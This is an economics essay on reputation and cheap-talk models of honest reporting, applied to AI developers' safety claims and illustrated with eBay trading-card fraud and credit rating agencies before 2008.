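Both $\mu$ and $\rho$ affect how long the score takes to reach its resting level, but neither affects the level itself. In a simulation with $\rho = 0.05$, the score of a sender that lied at a constant rate started at 0.1 and typically took 103 periods to get close to that level, which is more than eight years for a developer that reports monthly.

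### Buyers who believe the score

A buyer's response depends on what the paper calls tolerance, $M$. If a good product is worth 1 to the buyer, missing one costs a further $c_o$ and buying a bad one costs $c_l$, then

$$M = \frac{1+c_o}{c_l}$$

Tolerance is close to the $\theta$ of the platform model. Buyers differ, and $M$ is the median. Under the distribution of tolerances that Arcaklioglu and Eksin choose, the share of buyers who act on a favourable report is

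$$\frac{\mu M}{\mu M + (1-\mu)(1-r)}$$

These buyers take the score at face value and treat $1-r$ as the sender's lying rate. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where 30% of products are good and $M = 1$, which means the typical buyer loses as much from a bad product as it gains from a good one. Each row shows the policy that earns the sender the most in the long run.

| Detection probability $\gamma$ | Share of bad products the sender admits to | Public score | Sales per period |
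|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62% | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.80 |

An entirely honest sender would make 0.30 sales per period in every row. As detection gets worse, the sender becomes less honest and its score goes up. Comparing a developer's record on easily checked coding claims with its record on weapons risk would therefore be a mistake, because the developer might have the better record on the subject it lies about more.

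Now suppose that buyers know $\gamma$ and correct for the missing lies. They can turn the formula around and work out the lying rate from the score:

$$u = \frac{1-r}{1-(1-\gamma)r}$$

At $\gamma = 0.3$, the sender in the table lies half the time and recommends 65% of its products. Buyers who trust its score of 0.77 follow 65% of those recommendations, which gives 0.42 sales per product. Buyers who correct the score see that the sender lies half the time and follow only 46%, which gives 0.30 sales per product, the same as complete honesty. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove more generally that when the score adjusts slowly and buyers correct it, the sender can do no better than always telling the truth or always lying, so it gains from managing its score only when buyers don't correct it.

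But correction doesn't always make the sender honest. The sender does best by always telling the truth if $M$ is below 1 and by always lying if $M$ is above 1, because enough buyers will then take the risk anyway. Customers who are eager for a new AI model and have little to lose from a bad one might get no useful information from a developer's reports, however well they understood its record.

With buyers who take the score at face value, honesty is optimal only if $M \le \gamma$. Suppose an honest sender starts to lie at a very small rate $u$. It gains $(1-\mu)u$ sales of bad products, but its score drops by about $\gamma u$, so it loses about $(1-\mu)\gamma u/M$ sales of good products. Lying therefore increases total sales unless $\gamma/M$ is at least 1. If the platform catches one lie in a hundred and $c_o$ is zero, the sender stops lying only if the typical buyer fears a bad product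 at least a hundred times as much as it values a good one. A regulator worried about catastrophe may well be that cautious, but the sender responds to its whole audience, which is mostly customers.

The sender in this model lies even though it is as patient as a sender can be. It cares about its average sales over an endless future, but a detected lie lowers its score by only a few points, which it can earn back.

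### Do people correct for what they can't see?

Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers take the score at face value rather than deriving this. To justify the assumption, they cite evidence that ratings on real platforms are inflated.

In *Estimating trading risks through online feedback* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2008), Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood studied 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Feedback on eBay was 99% positive, but they estimated from the pattern of who left feedback, who stayed silent and who commented first that buyers were satisfied only 78.9% of the time. Traders could see and answer each other's reviews, so some probably kept quiet for fear of retaliation. An outside tester who depends on a developer for early access to its models may have a similar reason to keep quiet.

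The eBay figures show that a record can be badly inflated, but not that readers are fooled by it. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) comes closer to testing that, using an investment game in which players could learn from other people's outcomes. It found strong evidence of selection neglect, which means treating the cases one sees as typical. An earlier version of the paper reports that players did this even though they had full information about how the data arose. A regulator with specialist staff should do better than players in a laboratory game, but it would also need to know $\gamma$, the share of lies that are caught, and nobody gives regulators that number. A score of 0.83 implies that the sender lies 29% of the time if the platform catches half of all lies, and 80% of the time if it catches one in twenty.

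### Building up trust in order to spend it

A sender could tell the truth until its score is high, lie until the score is low, and then start again. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that, in the limit where the score adjusts very slowly, neither this cycle nor any other policy earns more on average than keeping the score at the single best level.

This is because a given amount of credibility is worth a fixed amount of sales at each level of the score. The sender makes extra sales by lying while its score falls, then gives up sales of the same value while it rebuilds the score. It therefore gains nothing over a full cycle, which returns the score to where it started.

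At realistic speeds of adjustment, the proof gives only a loose upper limit on what cycling could add. With $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.05$, it allows an extra 0.39 sales per period, which would almost double the sender's earnings. The best policy a computer search found added practically nothing, so the result seems to hold in that case. At $\gamma = 0.01$ and the same speed, the upper limit is far above one sale per period, the most a sender could make. The proof therefore sets no useful limit when the score adjusts fairly fast and detection is very rare, and the paper's search for better policies didn't cover that case.

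The averages also leave out a one-time gain. In the simulations, a sender that began with a score of 0.95 and lied until its score fell to the best level made about seven more sales than its long-run rate would have given it. Those sales have no effect on an average over an endless future, but they would matter to a developer that expected the AI race to end within two years. Arcaklioglu and Eksin leave impatient senders to later work.

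Cycles do increase earnings when demand is seasonal. In one simulation, sales at the peak were worth three times as much as at the trough. A sender that built up its score while demand was rising and used it up at the peak earned 5.4% more than one with a constant policy when a season lasted 200 periods. The gain was 1.3% with seasons of 400 periods and negligible with 1,000. AI developers don't have seasons like these, but some releases matter far more than others, and a developer knows its own launch schedule. A run of unusually frank system cards before a major launch could mean that the developer is honest or that it is preparing to mislead people about that launch.

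Arcaklioglu and Eksin also conjecture that long cycles benefit the sender if switching between honesty and lying has a fixed cost. They support this with simulations but have no proof. A sender that lies at random at a constant rate never has to switch.

### Journalists as the keepers of the record

No platform keeps an official honesty score for AI developers, and much of what the public knows about their conduct comes from the press. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) ask whether press coverage alone could make developers build safe products. They use evolutionary game theory, in which nobody plans ahead and strategies that earn more become more common.

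Developers in the model build either safe or unsafe products, and safe ones cost more. Users have four strategies: adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a free outlet whose verdicts are no better than chance, or pay for an outlet that investigates and is usually right. The outlets judge whether a product is safe, and developers make no reports of their own. The model therefore applies to capability reports only where an unsafe product comes with an assurance that it is safe.

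Only readers of the good outlet give a developer any reason to build safely, since everyone else adopts safe and unsafe products equally often. If these readers make up a share $x$ of users, the outlet is right with probability $a$, an adoption earns the developer $b$ and safety costs $c$, then safety pays when

$$x(2a-1)b > c$$

This follows from the payoffs in the paper. In one of its simulations, the outlet is right 90% of the time, $b$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.1, so safety has the higher payoff once 31% of users read the good outlet. If the outlet were right 62.5% of the time or less, safety wouldn't have the higher payoff even if everyone read it.

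Users have a threshold too. With the payoffs from the same simulation, a user does better to adopt everything and save the cost of the subscription once about 88% of developers are safe. So when good journalism makes enough developers safe, users stop paying for it. Unsafe developers then multiply among the trusting users until the good outlet is worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues find these cycles in their equations and in simulations of small populations.

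They look like the build-and-exploit cycles above, but no developer plans them. They arise because users change how closely they check, whereas the detection probability in the score model is fixed. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models this more directly by letting users choose between strategies that differ in how often they monitor a developer they deal with repeatedly.

Safe development can also collapse for good. In most of the settings that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues studied, it failed if safety cost more than about 0.25 or investigation more than about 0.35, compared with a benefit of 0.4 from adoption. Even with favourable costs, 38.6% of the roughly 1.2 million starting mixes of strategies ended with only unsafe developers and users who adopted nothing. In one example, the population cycled if half the developers were safe at the start and collapsed if 45% were. The small populations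 could recover because a few individuals in them kept trying new strategies at random.

The good outlet in that model always investigates. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) lets commentators decide whether to investigate, and adds regulators as a fourth population. Investigating has a cost, but commentators who do it are always right, while those who don't are sometimes wrong. Commentators receive a reputational reward for being right and a reputational penalty for being wrong.

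If a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time, the paper's payoffs make investigation worthwhile only when the reward and the penalty together exceed twice the cost of investigating, even if every user follows the commentators. If only half the users follow them, the sum must exceed four times the cost. In the simulations, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when both the reward and the penalty were low. When commentators reliably investigated developers, products were safe with hardly any effort from regulators. Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, and the commentators again investigated when the reputational reward was high. Since the prompts stated the payoffs, this result is weak evidence of how journalists behave.

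This model rewards or penalises a commentator every time, as if the audience always found out who was right. That is realistic for a chatbot's silly answers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recall that in 2024 Google's search feature suggested adding glue to pizza, and that Google improved it after widespread mockery. But a journalist who repeated a developer's false claim that its AI model could not help weapon-makers would probably never face a correction, because the evidence needed to disprove the claim would be missing.

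Developers can also influence what journalists find out. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a Vox investigation that found clauses in OpenAI's contracts barring departing employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the coverage, but until then they discouraged some of the people best placed to expose a false report from speaking out. In the score model, a developer that can silence its former staff can lower $\gamma$.

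### What a clean record is worth

The correction formula fails for a developer with a perfect score. If $r = 1$, it gives a lying rate of zero for any value of $\gamma$, because it assumes a record long enough for the score to have settled. AI developers have published too few reports for their scores to settle.

A clean record is weaker evidence of honesty when observers catch fewer lies. Suppose a regulator considers a developer equally likely to be completely honest or to lie about half of its unsafe models. The developer has had ten unsafe models, and nobody has caught it lying about any of them. If observers catch 30% of lies, a half-honest developer would have only a 20% chance of a clean record, so the regulator should now be 84% confident that the developer is honest. If they catch 1% of lies, a half-honest developer would have a 95% chance of a clean record, so the regulator's confidence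 should rise from 50% to just 51%. To reach 95% confidence, the regulator would need a clean record over 19 unsafe models if observers catch 30% of lies, and over 588 if they catch 1%.

The regulator can learn more from admissions than from the absence of scandal. If it knew that seven in ten models were unsafe, it would expect an honest developer to report about seven in ten as unsafe, and a developer that was honest about only half of its unsafe models to report three or four. It could then notice a shortage of admissions even if nobody had caught a lie. But nobody knows the true proportion of models with dangerous capabilities, and an admission may also advertise the model if customers want the dangerous capability.

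The regulator could also try to estimate $\gamma$. If some event brought one group of developers under much closer scrutiny than otherwise similar ones, and three times as many false reports were found in that group, then ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of false reports. Without such an event, the regulator can at least ask who was checking each report at the time. If users and journalists check less carefully as a developer's reputation grows, its later clean reports are weaker evidence than its earlier ones.

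## A long public track record without commitment

In the platform model the sender could commit to a policy, and in the score model buyers took the sender's record at face value. A developer with neither advantage plays a repeated game of cheap talk. Receivers compare its past reports with what happened, and the only penalty for a lie is that they may stop believing it.

Best and Quigley analyse this situation in *Persuasion for the long run*. In their example, one product in three is good, and a customer buys if the product is at least as likely to be good as bad. The seller earns 1 per sale and meets a new customer each period. If it could commit to a recommendation policy, it would recommend every good product and half of the bad ones, and would sell two-thirds of its products, compared with one-third if it were completely honest.

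### When receivers see everything

If every customer can see all the seller's past recommendations and how each product turned out, honesty is possible. A lie gains the seller one sale, but if customers ignore the seller's recommendations from then on, the seller loses a third of a sale in each later period. The seller therefore tells the truth if $\delta$ is at least 0.75, the same threshold that the platform's truth-telling condition gives for these payoffs.

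The seller could also lie about half of its bad products, but it would earn nothing extra. To lie about only half of them, it must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, because if it preferred lying, it would lie every time and nobody would believe it. Each lie must therefore be followed by a period of disbelief in which the seller loses as much as it gained from the lie.

If the seller decides by tossing a coin, the coin could come up "truth" every time. Because the seller was indifferent at each toss, it would still have done as well as it could have expected. It would also never have sold a bad product, so it would have earned at most a third of a sale per period. So no other policy can earn it more than that on average.

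Customers lose too, because they go without useful advice while they ignore the seller. Best and Quigley call this pattern "trust cycles" in a 2016 draft of *Persuasion for the long run*.

Mistaken reviews lower the seller's earnings even when it is honest, just as false accusations did on the platform. If reviews are right with probability $a$, the seller can earn at most $(2a-1)/(3a)$ per period. This maximum is 0.333 with perfect reviews, 0.296 if they are right 90% of the time and 0.222 if they are right 75% of the time.

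Best and Quigley (2016) state the general result in *Honestly Dishonest* that, with a full record, reputation achieves the best persuasion policy if and only if honest reporting is already the sender's best policy. They call reporting "honest" whenever the sender's information fully determines its message, so a developer that always used the label "moderate risk" for five very different levels of danger would count as honest.

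The seller can get around this limit with a coin under a cup. It looks at the coin privately before each report, and everyone sees the coin after the sale. The seller lies about a bad product only if the coin shows heads. Customers can check afterwards that it kept to this rule, so they never need to punish it, and with perfect reviews it earns the full two-thirds. Cryptography could replace the coin and cup, as Best and Quigley point out, and this better way of verifying the seller's conduct would lead to more lies.

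### Ten reports judged together

A platform can also help the seller by hiding part of the record. In Best and Quigley's version, the platform publishes a single rating, good or bad. It checks the seller's recommendations in long blocks. If a block contains too many bad reviews, the rating turns bad for a fixed number of periods, during which customers ignore the seller. Customers see the current rating but not the individual reviews, and they don't know when the next check is due.

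In a small example, an AI developer values later sales almost as much as present ones, and a third of its models are safe. The platform judges ten reports together, once it knows which were false. The developer keeps its good rating if it has called at most three unsafe models safe. Otherwise, customers ignore its next eight reports.

The developer does best by reporting all its safe models truthfully, lying about the first three unsafe ones and then no longer lying. Breaking the limit would gain it at most about five extra sales in the rest of the block, but it would lose 5.1 sales from customers ignoring eight of its reports. The table compares this with the two benchmarks, assuming that a customer gains 1 from a safe model and loses 1 from an unsafe one.

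| Policy | Sales per ten reports | False "safe" reports | Customers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete honesty | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Up to three lies in ten | 6.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Best policy with commitment | 6.7 | 3.3 | 0 |

A customer who hears "safe" reasons that 3.3 of every 6.3 such reports, or 53%, are true, and buys. This works only because customers don't know where they are in the block. A customer who knew this was the first report would ignore it, knowing that the developer always says "safe" at that point.

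The same mechanism could enforce honesty if the platform allowed no lies. The threat would have to be 21 ignored reports instead of eight, partly because an honest developer makes fewer sales and so loses less when customers ignore it. Mistaken reviews would also be a problem with such short blocks. If one review in ten were wrong, an honest developer would fail a ten-report test with no allowance 29% of the time. Best and Quigley therefore use very long blocks, in which the allowance can be only slightly above the expected number of mistaken reviews.

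The published version of *Persuasion for the long run* concludes that coarse summaries can support, without loss, any equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk. These equilibria include complete honesty and the persuasion policy, so the sender's honesty depends on the platform's pass mark. Best and Quigley also consider a platform that takes a share of sellers' earnings. Such a platform sets a laxer test if customers' decisions to join depend little on how well they do there. Both sides gain from the summary when reviews are very unreliable, but when reviews are almost perfect, it almost certainly leaves sellers better off and customers worse off than the honest outcome that a full record could have supported.

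### Passing for a more principled sender

Receivers may also be unsure what kind of company they are dealing with. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) assumes some chance that the sender is committed to a fixed policy, regardless of profit. A committed sender always tells the truth about good products and lies about bad ones at a constant rate, low enough for receivers to trust it. An ordinary sender can imitate it. Receivers learn the truth after every report and see the whole record.

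A patient ordinary sender can then earn at least about as much as it would by committing to the policy it imitates. If that policy is close to the best persuasion policy, the sender earns nearly as much as it could with commitment. It avoids the costly punishments described above because an honest admission now improves its reputation. That gain can offset the profit from a lie, so customers don't have to stop listening.

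The sender tends to lie more as its reputation improves. When its reputation is very high, it lies about every bad product and receivers still believe it. Mathevet and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a possible real example, though only as an anecdote.

They also show that if a better reputation always brings more lying, a sufficiently patient sender's early reports are about as unreliable as under the best persuasion policy, even if the committed sender it imitates lies much less often. For example, if one model in three is safe, such a developer would lie about roughly half of its unsafe models, even if receivers suspected it of lying about only a tenth of them.

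The sender eventually loses this reputation for being trustworthy, according to Mathevet and colleagues' summary of *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004). The result assumes imperfect monitoring, meaning that outsiders get only noisy evidence of what the sender does.

A numerical example shows why noise has this effect. Suppose that customers are 99.9% sure that a developer is honest and think that a dishonest one would call every model safe. A third of models are safe, and reviews are right 90% of the time. One bad review of a model that the developer called safe lowers customers' confidence only to 98.1%, so an occasional lie barely hurts its reputation. But three such reviews in a row lower it to 13%. A trusted sender is tempted to lie because each lie does so little damage, but over a long enough record, receivers learn that it is dishonest.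 This may take a long time, so a patient sender can still earn nearly its commitment payoff first. Receivers who arrive later get no such benefit from its reputation.

Some senders may dislike lying. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei 2023) models this as a fixed psychological cost per lie that only the sender knows. Receivers see all past recommendations and outcomes. If they also knew the sender's lying cost, and it was smaller than the gain from a sale, the sender could never earn more than it would by telling the truth. Because the cost is private, a sender with a lower lying cost can profit by imitating one with a higher cost. With one good product in three and a lying cost of 0.1, it could earn up to about 0.63 per period if receivers think some senders have lying costs nearly as large as the gain from a sale.

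Pei also considers senders whose lying cost exceeds the gain from lying. Their best policy is to tell the truth, and they can do so in equilibrium. They can identify themselves by saying at the start that they are ethical. Unscrupulous senders have no reason to copy them, because receivers would then expect the truth every time and the senders would have to give up their profitable lies.

### Keeping promises

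Developers also publish safety frameworks, in which they state what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a similar promise. In each period a firm privately learns its costs, announces what it will do and then acts. Customers in later periods see whether it kept its word. An honest firm chooses its promises strategically but always keeps them, while an opportunistic firm can break them.

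This kind of reputation can fail if customers believe that mostly frauds promise high quality. An honest firm will then avoid that promise to look honest. It promises and delivers low quality, nobody buys, and customers never learn that their belief was wrong.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that a little doubt about what the firm is able to do solves the problem. If an honest firm is sometimes forced to deliver high quality, perhaps because an inspector is present, it sometimes has to promise high quality too. Customers then can no longer conclude from the promise that the firm is a fraud. They learn something each time the firm keeps a promise they distrusted, so an honest firm faces only a limited number of distrustful periods. In their example, with high quality worthwhile half the time and a 1% chance of each restriction, a very patient firm can count on at least 0.46 per period, out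 of an ideal 0.5.

In this model, a firm makes its promise after learning its costs, and a firm that promises little and delivers little has a perfect record. A developer could therefore keep every promise in its safety framework by weakening the framework whenever a commitment became expensive. To judge its record, outsiders would need to check what it promised and when it changed its promises, as well as whether it kept them.

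### When receivers see only what the sender said

For the most serious risks, receivers may never learn whether a report was true. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) studies a sender whose past messages are public but whose information stays private. Suppose a developer has called two-thirds of its models safe. The public tally would be the same whether that group included all the safe models or was chosen at random.

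Luo and Wolitzky show that a patient sender can still secure its commitment payoff if the policy it wants to be known for is the most profitable among policies with the same tally. Receivers must also think the sender might be committed to that policy, and be able to tell it apart from the other fixed policies they consider possible. Pure cheap talk doesn't meet the first condition because swapping a true "safe" for a false one doesn't lower the sender's payoff, as in Lin and Liu's model.

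A small dislike of lying is enough to change this. Suppose a developer has 99 models, 33 of them safe, and wants to label 66 models "safe". If it dislikes lying at all, it will give the label to all 33 safe models first, since moving a label from a safe model to an unsafe one creates two false reports. It will still falsely label half of its unsafe models "safe". Luo and Wolitzky's result covers both this policy and complete honesty.

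The argument implies a bad outcome for receivers if the developer gains more from approval of a dangerous model than of a safe one, as it may when the model is good at hacking. If the extra gain outweighs its dislike of lying, the developer would do best to give all 66 "safe" labels to the 66 unsafe models. Its tally of labels would be exactly as expected, even though every "safe" label would be false.

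In Jain's (2026) *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, the sender (here, the developer) also never learns what the receiver did. The receiver can only count messages, and it enforces a quota. For example, it might treat exactly six reports in each block of nine as "safe". A seventh "safe" would then count as "unsafe", and once the sender had used its three "unsafe" reports, any further "unsafe" would count as "safe". Jain proves that with long enough blocks and patient players, a sender that values every approval equally can earn its full Bayesian-persuasion payoff this way.

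The quota can require a regulator to approve a model that the developer has just called unsafe. With blocks of nine, and a developer that calls two-thirds of its models safe on average, this would happen in 35% of blocks. Jain accepts that the receiver doesn't always act in its own interest, but notes that such cases become a negligible share of all reports as blocks get longer. The proof uses a notion of equilibrium that ignores very small gains. Earlier work that Jain cites found that repetition gives such a sender no benefit under a stricter notion, which requires the receiver to act on its beliefs every time.

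Best and Quigley reject a simple message budget because even a slightly impatient seller would use its entire allowance of "buy" recommendations on the first customers, who would therefore ignore them. A budget is more promising when the sender advises many people at once, because then no customers come first.

In 2002, an American association of securities dealers introduced a rule that made brokerages disclose how often they gave each recommendation. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 51% almost immediately and to 42% by the following year, and share prices began to respond more strongly to those recommendations. Disclosure therefore seems to have made the advice more credible, although the figures don't show how many of the remaining "buy" recommendations were honest.

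### What the sender does with its credibility

Most of these theorems are about whether reputation can give the sender what commitment would give it. If it can, receivers are right to act on the reports, and the sender uses its credibility to follow the policy it likes best. In both Best and Quigley's example and the regulator's, that policy makes half of all favourable reports false and leaves the receivers no better off.

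A sender may behave badly even when it could earn its commitment payoff through good conduct. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) cites a proof that a standard reputation model has many equilibria in which the sender rarely takes the action it would have committed to. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) derives two limits on the sender's conduct, neither of which guarantees that receivers benefit: receivers must be willing to respond as they do, and the sender must earn at least about its commitment payoff.

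The sender prefers to tell the full truth if its dislike of lying outweighs the gain from lying, as with Pei's ethical senders. Its preferred policy is also very close to the full truth if receivers insist on near certainty, because they then tolerate very few lies.

Without commitment, whether reports are truthful depends on what receivers can see and who sets the standard. If receivers know the sender's motives, a full and accurate record makes honesty as profitable as any other policy. But it doesn't rule out equilibria in which the sender lies or receivers ignore the reports. A platform that wants honesty can enforce it by setting a strict pass mark.

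### Developers with few releases

A developer that releases only a handful of very different models may never build the long record that these theorems require. This objection is weaker against the simplest case, where customers see everything and threaten to ignore a seller that lies. That threat works from the first report, because it depends on the many reports still to come. But it works only if customers already expect honesty. If they expect the reports to be uninformative, the seller has no credibility to protect, and that expectation is also an equilibrium.

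The possibility of a committed sender can rule out the worst outcomes, but receivers need time to learn. In Luo and Wolitzky's proof, the sender may earn the lowest possible payoff while receivers learn, and this phase is negligible only because the sender is extremely patient. If learning took 60 reports, a developer that reported monthly would need five years. If it discounted the future at 10% a year, the period after those five years would account for only 62% of the value of its future. With one report a year, learning would take 60 years.

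Outside news can also weaken reputation. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) study a monopolist that fights new competitors to seem tough. Its reputation is worth less when fewer periods remain, as with the sender facing a last release. News from other sources about the monopolist's true character reduces its incentive to build a reputation, because the news will erode whatever it builds. Leaks about a developer's character might have the same effect. Evidence that a particular report was false is different, because it leads to punishment for the lie itself.

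Differences between releases cause a separate problem. The reporting models assume that the chance of a good product stays the same, or at least follows a stable pattern that receivers know. If AI models become more dangerous over time, a developer that calls fewer of them safe may be no more honest than before. Promise-keeping is less vulnerable to this because customers only need to check whether the firm did what it said, so Fudenberg and colleagues' result still holds when the firm's circumstances change from period to period.

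A developer's record may also be longer than its list of releases, since one system card can contain dozens of claims. If outsiders could check them separately, a few cards might provide as much evidence as a long series of reports that each make one claim. But the claims in a card often rely on the same staff and testing methods, so one mistake can make many of them false at once. Fifty claims may therefore provide much less evidence than fifty independent reports.

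## Trading cards and credit ratings: two markets that relied on reputation

Many eBay sellers have a public record of hundreds of completed sales, which AI developers lack. In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato (2006) bought baseball cards and had them professionally graded to test what buyers could learn from such records. A grader scores a card's condition from 1 to 10, charges $6 to $20 and seals the card in a plastic case. Someone who buys an ungraded card online has only the seller's description and perhaps a blurry scan.

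### What sellers claimed and what arrived

Between April and December 2001, Jin and Kato followed 1,124 auctions of five well-known cards. A third of the cards (372) were ungraded, and sellers claimed a grade of 9 or 10 for 148 of those. Buyers had good reason to doubt such claims, because anyone who really had a 10 would have spent $20 to have it graded. In May 2001, copies of Ken Griffey Jr.'s 1989 card that a grader had scored 10 sold for an average of $1,450, while ungraded copies that the seller called a 10 sold for $94.

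Buyers still paid more when sellers claimed high grades. After controlling for the card, the seller's rating and the terms of the auction, Jin and Kato found that claiming a grade of 9 raised the price by 33% and claiming a 10 raised it by 51%, compared with claiming less than 9. On a card that would otherwise have sold for about $48, a seller who exaggerated earned roughly $16 to $25 more.

Jin and Kato then bought cards themselves each week from December 2001 to March 2002, some from the sellers who made the highest claims and some from sellers in the middle of the range. The table shows what they received for their money, based on values from a standard price guide and counting missing or counterfeit cards as worthless.

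| | Highest claims | Moderate or no claims |
|---|---|---|
| Cards paid for | 53 | 47 |
| Average grade claimed | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Never arrived or counterfeit | 9 | 2 |
| Average grade of the genuine cards | 7.30 | 7.37 |
| Average price paid | $73 | $48 |
| Average value of what arrived | $35 | $37 |

Sellers claimed a 9 or better for 66 of these 100 cards, and only one card in the whole sample reached a 9. (Jin and Kato bid high on purpose to make sure of winning, so the evidence that claims raise prices comes from the auctions they only watched.)

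Jin and Kato conclude that some buyers were naive rather than gambling on a small chance of a very valuable card. Given the grades they found for the Griffey card, $94 was a fair price for a risk-neutral buyer only if the chance of fraud was below zero. The actual rate of fraud among their Griffeys was 39%. Buyers of self-declared 10s were also less experienced, with an average eBay rating of 81, compared with 222 for buyers of graded cards.

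### What the feedback ratings revealed

A user's eBay rating was the number of trading partners who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback. The rating helped to identify frauds. Jin and Kato average ratings on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 45 for sellers who sent nothing or a counterfeit and about 200 for the other sellers. But among genuine cards, the seller's rating was unrelated to the card's grade.

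Buyers learned within weeks whether a card had arrived, and they left feedback about that. They would have had to pay a grader to check its condition, and few comments mentioned the item at all. The seller's rating was informative about delivery but useless for judging the claimed grade. In the platform model's terms, delivery was covered but the claimed grade largely was not.

The card sellers who exaggerated most also committed most of the fraud. This goes against the platform model, in which profits from permitted lies give the sender more reason to be honest elsewhere. The likely reason is that anyone could open a new eBay account for free, so sellers with low ratings had little to lose from either kind of lie. Sellers with high ratings tended to avoid bold claims, even though bold claims raised prices and high ratings didn't. Jin and Kato suggest that these sellers were protecting future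 sales, possibly of other goods.

Free accounts also made it profitable to build up trust and then exploit it. One seller who took Jin and Kato's money had first completed seven honest sales. He waited more than three weeks, until eBay had deleted the details of what he had sold, then ran 27 auctions within a week, 25 of them fraudulent, and abandoned the account. In the model of the public score, a sender gains nothing on average from such a cycle because it has to rebuild its score honestly, but this seller could skip that step because a new account was free.

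By Jin and Kato's rough estimate, fraud probably affected only about 3% of the online market for these cards. Two-thirds of the auctions they watched were for graded cards, so the buyer didn't need to trust the seller's opinion of the condition. Independent grading seems to have protected buyers from exaggeration much better than reputation did. By 2005 eBay was encouraging the use of grading certificates and offering sellers a way to verify their identity. It still published only the rate of fraud that buyers reported to its protection programme, usually under 0.1%.

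### When reputation disciplines a rating agency

Credit rating agencies have far more to lose than a card seller, and they can't change their names every few weeks. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008 the agencies also rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans or bonds and divide the income into layers called tranches. The safest tranche is paid first and usually gets the top rating, AAA. The bank that assembled a CDO paid for its rating and wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because investors accept less interest on AAA debt.

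After the crisis, critics accused the agencies of having been deliberately lax. The agencies replied that laxity would have put their reputations at too much risk. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined that defence in *Rating the raters*. In their model, it holds only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from sources other than complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

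A simpler calculation, which is not theirs, shows why the mix of income matters. Suppose that in each period an agency earns $A$ from rating ordinary bonds. It also rates one complex product, for which it earns a fee $K$ only if it awards the top rating, and a share $\mu$ of these products deserve it. Investors detect a false rating with probability $q$, and the agency then loses all its future income. As in the platform's truth-telling condition, honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

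$$\frac{q\,\delta}{1-\delta}\,(A+\mu K) \;\ge\; K$$

Rearranging this gives the smallest share of an honest agency's income that must come from ordinary bonds:

$$\frac{A}{A+\mu K} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\mu q\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$, that share is 10% if investors detect one false rating in five, 55% if they detect one in ten and 78% if they detect one in twenty. Income from rating ordinary bonds works as a deposit, because an agency could lose it by falsely rating a CDO but can't increase it that way. A boom in complex products makes this income smaller relative to the gain from false ratings. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as such products multiplied.

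In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro model credit ratings when fees, default rates and expectations about the future vary. In their model, reputation disciplines rating agencies less during booms, because current fees are high and few securities default and expose a bad rating.

Mathis and colleagues present evidence that, other things being equal, the three main agencies rated a growing share of subprime mortgage securities AAA over the eight years before their paper. That fits their model, but the agencies could also have sincerely become too optimistic about house prices.

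### What the agencies' own models implied

Knowing what a rating agency itself believed helps to distinguish dishonesty from optimism. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs from January 1997 to December 2007 with the output of the agency's own model. They found that the AAA tranche was on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

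The usual factors that might justify an agency overruling its model explained little of the difference. The CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches according to the model received the largest increases. Analysts can know things that the model leaves out, but if the adjustments had reflected such knowledge, the CDOs with large adjustments should have held up about as well as the rest. Instead, they later suffered more severe downgrades, and the model's raw output proved more accurate than the published ratings.

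*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments within one rating agency. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions than the surveillance department, which had different financial incentives. Later downgrades were more likely where the ratings division had been especially favourable. This does not prove that any particular analyst lied, but it is hard to explain as an honest mistake by the agency as a whole, because its surveillance department had better estimates.

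Competition probably made things worse, though researchers disagree about how. An issuer could shop around and hire only the most generous agency. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that among CDOs built from asset-backed securities, tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. The two agencies often disagreed about a CDO's risks yet approved AAA tranches of the same size, which suggests that the stricter agency gave way to keep the business. The studies measure different outcomes for different sets of securities, so both explanations may be right.

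The rating agencies corrected their ratings late, and then very quickly. According to *The Credit Rating Crisis*, they made over 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone. They cut 500 tranches by more than ten notches, and more than 11,000 of the downgrades in the crisis were of securities rated AAA.

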